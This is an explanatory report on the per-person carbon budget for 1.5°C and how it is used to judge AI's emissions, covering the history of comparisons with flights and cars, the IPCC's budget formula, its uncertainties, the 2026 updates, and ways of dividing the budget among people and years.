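# The per-person carbon budget for 1.5°C as a yardstick for AI emissions

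## What the yardstick is and how it came to be applied to computing

The per-person carbon budget for 1.5°C is an estimate of how much carbon dioxide (CO2) each person could emit per year if global warming is to be kept to 1.5°C. Climate scientists estimate the total that the world can still emit, and dividing this total among people and years gives an annual amount for one person. The figures used to assess digital technology are mostly between half a tonne and one tonne. Researchers and campaigners use the budget as a yardstick for activities such as flying, watching video or using artificial intelligence (AI), by working out how much of one person's budget an activity's yearly emissions would take up.

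AI causes emissions mostly through its use of electricity. Training (the computation that builds a model) and inference (the computation that answers each request) run on specialised chips in data centres, and in many places coal or gas plants supply part of the power. Making the chips and constructing the buildings causes further emissions. An emissions figure in kilograms means little to most people, so since 2019 writers on the subject have looked for something to compare it with. The per-person carbon budget is one of the later comparisons.

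### A limit on the total

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments committed to holding warming "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement does not specify how much CO2 can be emitted within those limits. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates that amount.

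The conversion is possible because warming follows the sum of all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. Much of each tonne stays in the air for centuries, so emissions accumulate. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) describes the relation between this total and global surface temperature as near-linear, meaning that each further tonne adds about as much warming as the one before. Emitting ten tonnes in a single year therefore causes roughly the same eventual warming as emitting one tonne a year for ten years. Halving the world's yearly emissions would slow warming but not stop it. Warming more or less stops at net zero, when people remove as much CO2 from the air as they emit.

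A temperature limit thus implies a limit on total CO2 emissions. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* (2022) defines the remaining carbon budget as the maximum net CO2 that people can emit from a recent date while limiting warming to a given level with a given probability. Our World in Data's *How much CO2 can the world emit while limiting global temperature rise?* puts the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, or three and a half years of emissions at the 2026 rate.

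Timing matters because a data centre's emissions use up part of the budget at once, whereas any savings from AI, such as from running power grids better, come later and may not come at all. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget*, an essay accompanying a 2026 paper, calls the emissions that build up in the meantime "carbon debt".

### CO2, CO2e and the carbon footprint

CO2 is the main greenhouse gas that people emit, but methane, nitrous oxide and others also warm the planet. To add them up, analysts convert each into CO2 equivalent (CO2e). *Carbon dioxide equivalent*, a glossary entry from the UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES, defines this as the amount of CO2 with the same warming ability over a set period. The usual period is 100 years.

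The remaining carbon budget counts only CO2. Other gases affect its size, since the budget shrinks if the world fails to cut them, but their emissions are not subtracted from it. Most product footprints are in CO2e, which includes other gases, so dividing a footprint by the budget mixes units. The error is usually small for computing, because most of its emissions are CO2 from burning fuel for electricity, but it would be large for beef or rice, whose production emits methane.

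The IPCC glossary defines a carbon footprint as the total CO2 that an activity causes directly and indirectly, or that accumulates over a product's life. In everyday use, and in most work on AI, the term also covers other greenhouse gases. A chatbot's footprint would include the emissions from powering and cooling its servers and from manufacturing their chips.

### The fraction

The yardstick itself is one division:

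**share of the budget = emissions of the activity in a year ÷ annual per-person budget**

Suppose the budget is a round 1,000 kg a year. An activity that emits 50 kg a year takes 5 percent of it and leaves 950 kg for food, heating, travel and everything else. An activity that emits 2,000 kg a year takes 200 percent, so the person would exceed the budget even if they cut all their other emissions to zero. An activity that takes less than 100 percent can still put the person over budget, because everything else they do has to fit into the same 1,000 kg. An average diet alone takes about that much today.

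This reading holds only when the emissions in the numerator belong to one person. A language model may serve hundreds of millions of people. A result of 200 percent would mean that the model uses two people's budgets, which is very little for a service of that size. The analyst has to divide the emissions by the number of users first, or express the result as a number of people's budgets.

### From cars and flights to household chores

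The practice of comparing AI emissions with more familiar ones goes back to a table on the first page of *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum measured the power that chips drew while training language models, multiplied it by the training times in published papers, added 58 percent for cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity into emissions at the US average rate. (The rate was for CO2, though the table's heading reads CO2e.) The table lists the results alongside the emissions from one passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco, an average person over a year, an average American over a year, and a car over its lifetime, including fuel.

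The largest entry, 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), or about as much as five cars, became famous. It was for a neural architecture search, an automated trial of many designs for a network. Training the network once came to 192 pounds, about 3,000 times less. Many later articles dropped this distinction and presented the five-car figure as the emissions from training an AI model.

The estimate was also far too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated it for the hardware and data centre actually used. Most of them worked at Google, where the search had been run. Their figure was 88 times lower, at 3.2 tonnes after allowing for Google's purchases of clean power. They also used a flight for comparison, but put a passenger's round trip between San Francisco and New York at 1.2 tonnes, a third more than the 0.9 tonnes given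 by Strubell and colleagues, so the emissions from the flight were uncertain too.

The 2019 comparisons stayed in use after the correction. *Toward Responsible AI Use* (Thelisson, Mika and colleagues, 2023) reprinted a chart of them, and *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) still cited the flight. Researchers also began to give equivalents for their own projects' emissions, using tools such as the calculator from *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (2019). *ClimateGAN* (2021) reports 363 kg of CO2e for a system that generates pictures of flooded streets, and equates this with 900 miles by car, a return flight from Paris to Saint Petersburg, or 42 percent of a US household's yearly energy use. The household figure looks wrong, because it implies that a household emits under 0.9 tonnes a year, while a much-repeated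 equivalent for OpenAI's GPT-3 (552 tonnes, or 120 US homes for a year) implies 4.6 tonnes (own arithmetic in both cases).

Once chatbots became widely used, attention moved from training to use, and the comparisons turned to kitchen appliances. Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, compared a common estimate of 0.0029 kilowatt-hours per ChatGPT query with an electric oven, which uses 4 kilowatt-hours in an hour. Roasting a tray of potatoes for an hour therefore uses as much electricity as 1,379 messages. With the lower estimate he also quotes, 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, the figure would be more than 13,000 (own arithmetic). Both estimates are for single chat replies, and an AI agent that works through a long task uses far more.

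Average national footprints became a popular comparison for the emissions from training runs. *Carbon Literacy for Generative AI*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, converted the training emissions of 13 models into average per-capita footprints and into the number of trees needed to absorb the emissions. Outlook Business' *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American* put an average American's annual emissions at 18 tons, which matches the 2019 table if the tons are US short tons.

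The blogger Masley, in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, collected some two dozen comparisons of this kind and objected to nearly all of them. Two websites equated the emissions from training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with the yearly emissions of 938 and 1,550 Americans respectively, without dividing by the number of users. Masley divided a high estimate of 15,000 tonnes among 100 to 200 million weekly users and got 75 to 150 grams each, roughly the emissions from making a compact disc. His figure helps a user who wonders about their own share, but it is less useful for judging whether the industry's total is too high. Comparisons with a flight or an oven don't help with that either, because they include no standard for how much is too much.

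### Comparing with a limit

The per-person carbon budget comes from climate science, and environmental analysts applied it to digital technology as a whole before they applied it to AI. In *Digital Technologies in Europe*, a study for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, Benqassem, Bordage and colleagues (2021) added up the 2019 emissions of devices, networks and data centres serving the EU and the United Kingdom. The total was 185 million tonnes of CO2e, which was 4.2 percent of European emissions and 40.7 percent of Europe's share of the global climate limit.

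Both percentages describe the same 185 million tonnes. They differ almost tenfold because Europeans emit almost ten times their share of the limit. The study's figures imply emissions of about 8.5 tonnes per person, against an allowance of just under 0.9 tonnes (own arithmetic from its totals and its 361 kg of digital emissions per inhabitant). The 4.2 percent is the rougher figure, as Benqassem and colleagues acknowledge, because some of the digital emissions come from factories outside Europe, while the European total excludes emissions from imports.

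Comparing an activity's emissions with what people emit now measures its share of current emissions. If other emissions rise, that share falls and the activity looks better, even though its own emissions haven't changed. When the comparison is with what people may emit, extra emissions from any source shrink the remaining budget, so the same activity takes up a larger share of next year's allowance. The choice of average also matters, because the average American emits far more in a year than the average person worldwide.

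The two estimates for the 2019 architecture search show how much this matters. The table shows each estimate divided by the equivalents from Strubell and colleagues, converted from pounds, and by an annual budget of 985 kg of CO2e per person (own arithmetic). The budget figure comes from the European Commission and recurs in French studies.

| Set against | 284 tonnes (2019 estimate) | 3.2 tonnes (2021 correction) |
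|---|---|---|
| A car's lifetime (57 tonnes) | 5 | 0.06 |
| An average American's year (16.4 tonnes) | 17 | 0.2 |
| An average human's year (5.0 tonnes) | 57 | 0.6 |
| An annual per-person budget (0.985 tonnes) | 288 | 3.2 |

After the correction, the search falls well below one average person's yearly emissions and still takes up three people's budgets.

More studies have since used an explicit limit. Green IT's *Impacts environnementaux du numérique dans le monde* (2025), from a French association of specialists in digital sustainability, found that digital technology uses 40 percent of an internet user's yearly carbon budget for 1.5°C. Academic researchers reached about the same share for browsing, streaming and video calls. In the association's later study of AI, *Impacts environnementaux de l'intelligence artificielle dans le monde*, Bordage, Derreumaux and Alfonsi (2025) estimated the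 world's stock of AI servers from chip sales and projected emissions of 277 million tonnes of CO2e in 2030. At 985 kg per person, that is the yearly budget of 281 million people, which they present as 62 percent of the European Union's yearly carbon budget.

The arithmetic for 2030 is sound, but it is odd to compare AI's worldwide emissions with the carbon budget of 450 million Europeans. The same emissions would take 62 percent of that budget but only a little over 3 percent of the budgets of all 8.2 billion people alive today (own arithmetic), which is still a large share for one technology.

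Others want a limit but don't calculate anyone's share of it. Thelisson and colleagues built an index that scores companies from answers to a questionnaire. It is based on the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which combines minimum social standards with planetary boundaries, a set of nine limits for the Earth system, including one for climate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the Doughnut to a hypothetical future in which AI improves health and education while data centres push CO2 emissions further up. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) calls for metrics of absolute impact alongside relative efficiency, because cheaper computation leads people to use more of it. By June 2026, the French telecoms regulator, Arcep (2026), was recommending ways to keep the spread of AI compatible with planetary limits.

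### What every result depends on

Anyone who computes the fraction has to decide which global budget to start from, how to divide it, and which emissions to count.

The global budget depends on the temperature limit and the chosen odds of staying within it. Our World in Data estimates that the budget for an even chance of 2°C is about seven times the one for 1.5°C. Better odds make any budget smaller. Some limits in use are not remaining carbon budgets. For example, Bordage and colleagues describe their 985 kg as the amount a person can emit each year without causing warming, and they give no date or probability.

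The simplest way to divide the carbon budget is to give everyone alive the same amount. Other rules give more to poor countries or less to countries that have already emitted a lot. Any rule must also specify how many years the total has to last. The choice between rules can't be made on physical grounds, and the IPCC notes that the distribution depends strongly on "considerations of equity and other value judgements".

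Which emissions to count is also a choice. Patterson and colleagues counted the electricity for computers and data centres but not their manufacture. Bordage and colleagues included manufacture but left out networks and users' phones and laptops. For many physical products, common rules prescribe what a declaration must cover. *Amortizing AI training carbon footprint* points out that no such rules exist for training AI models, so each organisation decides for itself what to count and the figures are not comparable. In the European study of 2021, users' devices caused 65.5 percent of the climate impact of digital services and data centres 22.5 percent, so counting only data centres would have missed more than three quarters of the impact.

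## From the 1.5°C limit to a remaining global budget

To convert the 1.5°C limit into a quantity of CO2, climate scientists first estimate how much warming is left before the world reaches it. They subtract the warming that methane and other pollutants will probably cause, then divide the remainder by the warming that each tonne of CO2 causes.

### The warming from each tonne

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the near-linear relation that the IPCC describes. It is the fourth paper in a yearly series that updates the IPCC's main climate figures between its major reports, using the same methods.

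The line is nearly straight because several effects roughly cancel. Each additional tonne of CO2 traps a little less heat than the one before, since the gas already in the air absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths where CO2 is most effective. But oceans and plants take up a smaller share of emissions as the total rises, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. A similar balance holds over time. In the decades after a tonne enters the air, the sea absorbs part of it, which reduces the warming, while the sea's delayed response to the trapped heat adds to the warming.

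The slope of the line is the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions, or TCRE. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. One tonne therefore warms the planet by a little less than half a trillionth of a degree. A tonne has the same effect whether it comes from a car or from a power station that supplies a data centre, so very different activities can share one budget.

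The historical record gives a rough check on TCRE. Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, estimate that people emitted 755 billion tonnes of carbon between 1850 and 2025, or about 2,770 billion tonnes of CO2. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that much CO2 would cause 1.25°C of warming (own arithmetic). Forster and colleagues put all human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37°C. The two numbers are close because the other pollutants largely offset one another. Greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the world by more than 1.6°C by 2025, but particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight and offset part of that warming. The check is not independent, because scientists partly use the same records to estimate TCRE.

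### The formula

The IPCC calculates the remaining carbon budget like this:

**remaining carbon budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases − warming after net zero) ÷ TCRE − correction for Earth-system feedbacks**

Everything inside the brackets is in degrees. Dividing by TCRE converts the degrees into tonnes.

The limit is 1.5°C above the average for 1850–1900, which stands in for the pre-industrial climate because few usable temperature records are older.

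Warming so far means only human-caused warming, averaged over ten years. Natural swings such as El Niño can make a single year warmer or cooler than the trend, so one year above 1.5°C does not mean the world has passed the limit by this measure. Forster and colleagues combine three statistical methods to separate human influence from the effects of volcanoes, the sun and chance. For 2016–2025, they estimate 1.24°C of human-caused warming, compared with 1.26°C of observed warming.

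The term for other gases also includes particles, and it depends on what governments and companies do. Cutting methane, which comes partly from farming and gas leaks, reduces warming, but cutting sulphur dioxide increases it, because the gas forms reflective particles that now offset some of the warming. Much of the sulphur dioxide comes from coal and oil that the world has to stop burning. For the published budget, Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about 50 percent, nitrous oxide by about 20 percent and sulphur dioxide by about 80 percent, which are the median cuts in scenarios where the world reaches net-zero CO2. The net effect is a small amount of further warming.

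The "zero emissions commitment" is the further warming, or cooling, that past CO2 emissions would cause after emissions reached net zero. The IPCC's central estimate is zero, because the ocean's continuing uptake of CO2 roughly offsets the ocean's delayed warming. The commitment therefore drops out of the main calculation, although its uncertainty is large.

The feedback correction accounts for processes missing from the climate models used to estimate TCRE, mainly the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. It reduces the budget by about 26 billion tonnes for each further degree of warming, so the correction is small when only a few tenths of a degree remain.

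Warming so far is measured as a ten-year average, so the calculated budget starts from the middle of that period. As a last step, analysts subtract the CO2 emitted since then to get a budget that starts today.

### The IPCC's 500 billion tonnes

The table applies the formula to the values in chapter 5 of the IPCC's 2021 report. The sum is our own calculation, and the allowance for other gases is the rounded amount that the published budgets imply.

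| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Limit | 1.50°C |
| Less human-caused warming, average of 2010–2019 | 1.07°C |
| Less future warming from other gases and particles | about 0.10°C |
| Less warming after net zero | 0°C |
| Warming left for CO2 | 0.33°C |
| Divided by TCRE (0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes) | 733 billion tonnes |
| Less feedback correction (26 billion tonnes × 0.43) | 11 billion tonnes |
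| Less CO2 emitted from 2015 to 2019 | 210 billion tonnes |
| Budget from the start of 2020 | 512 billion tonnes |

The IPCC, which rounds its budgets to the nearest 50 billion tonnes, gives a remaining budget of 500 billion tonnes of CO2. People had already emitted about 2,400 billion tonnes by the end of 2019, so roughly a sixth of the total that the limit allows was left.

The 0.33°C in the middle of the table is a small difference between two large numbers, so an error that would hardly matter in an estimate of total warming can change the budget by a large fraction. A hundredth of a degree changes the budget by 22 billion tonnes (own arithmetic), and no thermometer network can reliably resolve nineteenth-century temperatures that finely.

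### What the 50 percent means

The 500 billion tonnes come with a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. This percentage reflects only uncertainty about TCRE. Scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate responds to CO2, so the IPCC treats TCRE as a bell curve centred on 0.45°C. The central value gives the 50 percent budget. For a 67 percent chance, the calculation uses a higher value, which the true TCRE has a 67 percent chance of not exceeding. The budget is then smaller because a higher TCRE means more warming per tonne.

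| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | TCRE used, °C per 1,000 billion tonnes (own arithmetic) | Budget from the start of 2020, billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 percent | 0.28 | 900 |
| 33 percent | 0.37 | 650 |
| 50 percent | 0.45 | 500 |
| 67 percent | 0.53 | 400 |
| 83 percent | 0.62 | 300 |

The carbon budget for a 17 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C is three times the budget for an 83 percent chance, although both are based on the same climate science.

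Suppose the world kept to the 50 percent budget by emitting exactly 500 billion tonnes after 2019 and then reaching net zero. Warming would peak at about 1.6°C if TCRE is 0.62, and at about 1.4°C if it is 0.28 (own arithmetic, holding the other terms fixed). So most of the uncertainty in the 50 percent figure is about whether warming would end up about a tenth of a degree above or below 1.5°C.

The terms that the percentage leaves out are at least as uncertain, and the IPCC lists their effects separately. The uncertainty in past warming alone could shift the budget by 550 billion tonnes either way, and the uncertainty in warming after net zero could shift it by 420 billion. Each is about as large as the 50 percent budget itself. Uncertainty in how the climate responds to other gases and particles could shift the budget by 220 billion, and so could people's choices about how much of them to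 emit. Recent CO2 emissions are better known, with an uncertainty of only 20 billion. These figures can't be added up, partly because past warming and TCRE are not independent of each other.

The "50 percent chance" therefore depends on the estimate of past warming being right, other gases falling as assumed, and warming stopping at net zero. Including the extra uncertainties mainly spreads the budgets further apart, so the budgets for a high chance of staying within the limit shrink. When Forster and colleagues include them, some budgets for low temperature limits become negative, which means that the world is already committed to passing the limit even if CO2 emissions stopped now.

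### The case for 67 percent

A 50 percent budget is as likely to be too large as too small. A budget that is too small makes the world cut emissions sooner than the limit requires, at some expense, while one that is too large leaves surplus CO2 in the air that will have to be removed. There is very little capacity to remove it. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, removal methods other than conventional ones such as planting forests currently offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions.

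This asymmetry is a good reason to keep a safety margin, as people do with bridges and drug doses. The reason is stronger because the "67 percent" attached to a budget leaves out some uncertainties, so the real chance of staying within 1.5°C is less certain than that figure implies. In the 2021 figures, the margin reduced the budget by 100 billion tonnes, or a fifth.

There is no scientific reason to choose 67 percent in particular, however. Someone who finds a one-in-two risk of failure unacceptable may also reject one in three. How much risk to accept depends on how bad warming above 1.5°C would be and what faster cuts would cost, and people disagree about both. Comparing studies requires using the same odds throughout, and the 50 percent budget is practical for this because most headline figures use it. It is best read as a central estimate, not as a safe limit.

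### "More than 50 percent" on emission pathways

The IPCC's work on emission pathways uses a similar percentage with a different meaning. A pathway is a computer-modelled account of how the world's energy use, farming and emissions might develop up to 2100. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions sorted the pathways into eight categories, C1 to C8, by how much warming they lead to. In a dataset for the synthesis report that followed, the IPCC (2025) describes the C1 pathways as limiting warming "to 1.5°C (>50%) with no or limited overshoot" and labels the C3 pathways "2°C (>67%)".

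The ">50%" in the C1 label refers to the temperature in 2100. A C1 pathway may exceed 1.5°C by up to about 0.1°C for several decades, as long as it has a better-than-even chance of being back below the limit in 2100. Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about how to limit warming* gives a median C1 pathway in which warming peaks at about 1.6°C and then falls to about 1.3°C by 2100. The median chance that a C1 pathway never exceeds 1.5°C is 38 percent.

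The carbon budget, by contrast, applies to the peak: at the stated odds, warming never passes 1.5°C.

The probabilities for pathways and budgets are also calculated differently. For a pathway, analysts run a simplified climate model many times with different settings, so the probability reflects uncertainty about other gases and past warming as well as about TCRE. The probability given for a budget reflects only uncertainty about TCRE.

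The median C1 pathway emits about 510 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2020 and net zero, almost the same as the 50 percent budget. Even so, a C1 pathway has only a 38 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C throughout. An analyst who saw only the similar totals could wrongly conclude that the pathway keeps within the budget and has an even chance. Many of these pathways return to 1.5°C by removing CO2 on a large scale after net zero, which the budget formula does not include.

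### World emissions and the budget in 2026

The world has now emitted most of the 500 billion tonnes that remained from 2020. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists that adds up the world's CO2 emissions each year, expects 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Fossil fuels and cement account for 38.2 billion of the 2026 total, and changes in land use, such as deforestation and peat fires, for 5.1 billion. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) describes the total as a record, although fossil emissions are set to fall by 0.4 percent after the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. Emissions from peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia, linked to a strong El Niño, more than offset this fall.

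These totals are estimates. The project's full report, *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, puts the uncertainty for 2025 at 3.2 billion tonnes either way, more of it from land use than from fuel. According to Carbon Brief, the team also raised its figures for past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year because new research suggests that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than it had thought.

Forster and colleagues updated the budget using the IPCC's formula. They subtract 1.24°C of past warming and 0.10°C of future warming from other gases from 1.5°C, which leaves 0.16°C for CO2. Dividing by a TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives around 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of 2016–2025. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between that point and the end of 2025, and the feedback correction removes another 7 billion. The published result is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026,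 slightly less than the rounded inputs give.

At the 2025 rate of emissions, 130 billion tonnes would last a little more than three years, until early 2029. Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030. The dates differ because other pollutants also affect the temperature in the meantime, and because some warming from past CO2 may be delayed.

The new budget is 370 billion tonnes smaller than the IPCC's 2021 budget. About 250 billion tonnes of that is CO2 that people emitted from 2020 to 2025. Most of the rest, around 100 billion, comes from better modelling of airborne particles. These mask more warming than the models behind the IPCC's budget indicated, so temperatures will rise more as the air gets cleaner. Newer scenarios and a higher estimate of recent warming account for the remainder. Around a third of the decline would therefore have happened even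 if the world had emitted nothing since 2019.

As before, the budget is smaller for higher odds of staying within 1.5°C. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, a web page presenting this yearly series, lists 30 billion tonnes for an 83 percent chance. At the 2026 rate, the world used that up by about September. For a 67 percent chance, the same method gives about 80 billion tonnes, or less than two years of emissions (own arithmetic). The precautionary margin between the 50 and 67 percent budgets has halved, from 100 billion tonnes in the 2021 figures to about 50 billion. The budget has shrunk faster, so choosing 67 percent over 50 now cuts it by almost two fifths.

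### A budget that did not fall

The previous edition of the series also estimated the budget at 130 billion tonnes, which *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* reported in 2025. That estimate counted from the start of 2025. People emitted about 42 billion tonnes that year, but the estimate from the start of 2026 was again 130 billion.

Climate Change Tracker explains that estimated human-caused warming rose less than scientists had expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. This can happen because Forster and colleagues recalculate the whole budget with a new ten-year average instead of subtracting a year of CO2 from last year's budget. At a TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, a year's emissions of 42 billion tonnes correspond to 0.019°C of warming. A new estimate of past warming that is two hundredths of a degree lower than expected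 therefore offsets an entire year of world emissions.

Human-caused warming has been rising by about 0.027°C a year, but the estimate rose only 0.01°C, from the 1.36°C for 2024 that Friedlingstein and colleagues cite to 1.37°C for 2025. The shortfall of 0.017°C corresponds to 38 billion tonnes of CO2, nearly all of the year's emissions. This is our own arithmetic and only a rough check, since the formula uses ten-year averages. Part of the shortfall came from a new version of HadCRUT, one of the main temperature datasets, which slightly lowered the figures for past warming. Rounding to the nearest 10 billion tonnes can hide a little more of the year's emissions.

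The 42 billion tonnes still warmed the planet. Without the revision, the budget would have fallen to roughly 90 billion tonnes. Revisions can also lower the budget, in which case it shrinks by more than people have emitted.

### Why the Global Carbon Project gives 150 billion tonnes

In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project put the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, a figure Our World in Data also quotes. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget*, a summary by Australia's national science agency, specifies that this is for a 50 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C. It also lists budgets of 510 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. The real difference between the 150 and 130 billion tonne figures is larger than 20 billion tonnes, or less than half a year of emissions, because the two almost certainly start from different dates.

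Neither the project's announcement nor CSIRO's summary gives a start date, but the previous edition provides a clue. In *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, whose first version appeared in November 2025, Friedlingstein and colleagues gave 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. Forster and colleagues give 130 billion for the same date and odds.

A simple average explains both of the project's figures. It is the average of the IPCC's 500 billion tonnes and the latest figure then available from the yearly series, after subtracting from each the CO2 emitted since its own start date. This reconstruction is the report's own calculation, and all amounts in the table are in billions of tonnes.

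| | Counted from the start of 2026 | Counted from the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC's 500, less emissions since 2020 | 250 | 207 |
| Yearly series' 130, less emissions since its start date | 88 | 87 |
| Average | 169 | 147 |
| Global Carbon Project's figure | 170 | 150 |

The match is close in both years. If the 150 billion tonnes counted from the start of 2026, it wouldn't match the average of the IPCC's figure and the newest one from the yearly series, which would be 190 billion. The November figure therefore most likely starts in 2027 and gives equal weight to the IPCC's older estimate and the update by Forster and colleagues.

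With a common start date of 2027, Forster and colleagues' budget is about 87 billion tonnes and the Global Carbon Project's is 150 billion. The difference is about 63 billion tonnes, or a year and a half of emissions, compared with 20 billion between the headline figures. It comes from the inputs used to calculate the budgets, not from different estimates of how much CO2 people emit. Half of the Global Carbon Project's average still uses the IPCC's 2021 inputs, which include less hidden warming and a lower estimate of recent temperatures.

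The 130 billion tonnes is the better current estimate because the later inputs correct known shortcomings in the earlier ones. The average, however, protects against overreacting to a revision that the next edition might reverse. Whichever figure analysts use, they need to give its start date. Dividing 150 billion tonnes as if it were available from January 2026 adds a year of world emissions that the figure has probably already excluded.

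### How 0.05°C moves the budget

The budget is very sensitive to the estimate of past warming, which, unlike the start date, can't be settled by convention. If human-caused warming in 2016–2025 were 1.29°C instead of 1.24°C, the warming left for CO2 would fall from 0.16 to 0.11°C, and the budget would shrink by 0.05 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or 111 billion tonnes. The table shows the effect in both directions (own arithmetic, based on the published budget of 130 billion tonnes and annual emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes).

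| Human-caused warming, 2016–2025 | Budget from the start of 2026 | Years at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19°C | about 240 billion tonnes | 5.6 |
| 1.24°C | 130 billion tonnes | 3.0 |
| 1.29°C | about 20 billion tonnes | 0.4 |

This calculation holds the allowance for other gases fixed. Friedlingstein and colleagues use a rule of thumb of about 180 billion tonnes of CO2 for each 0.1°C of warming, less than the 222 billion that TCRE alone implies. Their budgets for higher temperature limits fit the same rule, because other gases usually contribute more as total warming rises. Under this rule, 0.05°C corresponds to 90 billion tonnes. By either method, the change exceeds two years of total global CO2 emissions.

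A revision of 0.05°C is plausible. The likely range for warming in 2016–2025 is 1.0 to 1.5°C, which extends five times that far on either side of the central estimate. Larger revisions have already happened. When Forster and colleagues recalculated human-caused warming for 2017 with current methods and data, they got about 0.1°C more than the 2017 figure in the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C. At today's TCRE, that difference corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, well above the whole remaining budget.

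TCRE may also change. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is preparing a new assessment of TCRE and of the warming after net zero for the next round of IPCC reports. Because so little warming is left before 1.5°C, a new TCRE would change the budget less than a new estimate of past warming would, unless the change in TCRE were large. Raising TCRE from 0.45 to 0.50°C would cut the total budget by about 36 billion tonnes (own arithmetic), which is less than one year of emissions.

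If the estimate of past warming rose by 0.05°C, the remaining budget would fall to less than a fifth of its present size. The share used by a data centre or chatbot would then grow more than fivefold, even if its electricity use stayed the same.

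## From the global budget to an amount per person per year

Once there is a global total, one more division gives the annual per-person budget:

**annual per-person budget = remaining carbon budget ÷ person-years**

A person-year is one person living for one year, so eight billion people living for 30 years make 240 billion person-years. The global carbon budget comes from climate science, but analysts choose how many people share it and how long it has to last, and these choices set the number of person-years it is divided by. Two analysts can therefore start from the same 50 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C and reach annual amounts per person that differ about twelvefold.

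### From two tonnes to 175 kilograms

Every row of the table divides the global budget equally among people. The totals are the IPCC's 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and Forster and colleagues' 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, both for a 50 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Istrate, Tulus and colleagues calculated the 626 kg in *The role of digital content consumption in environmentally sustainable lifestyles*, a study of web browsing, streaming and video calls. The other amounts are this report's own calculations.

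| Budget, billion tonnes | Years | People | Person-years | Annual per-person budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 years from 2020 | 8 billion throughout | 240 billion | 2,083 kg |
| 500 | 2020–2100 | UN projections | 799 billion | 626 kg |
| 130 | 2026–2050 | 8.2 billion throughout | 205 billion | 634 kg |
| 130 | 2026–2050 | UN projections | 226 billion | about 575 kg |
| 130 | 2026–2100 | 8.2 billion throughout | 615 billion | 211 kg |
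| 130 | 2026–2100 | UN projections | 733 billion | about 175 kg |

Dividing 500 billion tonnes by 626 kg gives the 799 billion person-years, which implies an average of 9.9 billion people over 81 years. The fourth and last rows use the UN's 2024 population projections of 8.3 billion in 2026, 9.7 billion in 2050 and a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Population growth reduces the annual amount per person by 9 percent if the budget has to last until 2050, and by 16 percent if until 2100.

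The largest amount in the table is almost twelve times the smallest. The difference in carbon budgets accounts for a factor of 3.8, and the difference in the number of person-years, which has nothing to do with the climate, accounts for the remaining factor of 3.1.

That second factor depends mostly on the end year. The carbon budget has no fixed end date because it covers all emissions until the world reaches net zero. An end year of 2050 makes sense if that happens around then, since nobody would need a share afterward. An end year of 2100 gives someone born in 2060 the same annual amount as someone alive today, which is fairer to them if they still need to burn fuel. But it assumes that the world keeps emitting at a low, steady rate for 75 years and then stops.

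Istrate and colleagues describe their amounts as what each person can emit per year until the world reaches net zero, but they divide the budget by the population up to 2100. This description fits the calculation only if the world reaches net zero in 2100. If it did so in 2050, the same 500 billion tonnes would allow each person about 1.8 tonnes a year, nearly three times as much (my calculation, using UN population projections).

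Adding up the population over all those years makes sense because whatever part of the carbon budget one generation uses is no longer available to the next. The study also uses limits that renew each year, such as 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water, and divides those by the number of people alive in the year concerned.

The supplement to the study also shows how the per-person budget changes with the temperature limit and the odds of staying within it. All amounts are in kilograms of CO2 per person per year from 2020.

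| Chance of staying within the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 percent | 1,126 | 1,815 | 2,878 |
| 33 percent | 813 | 1,314 | 2,127 |
| 50 percent | 626 | 1,064 | 1,689 |
| 67 percent | 501 | 876 | 1,439 |
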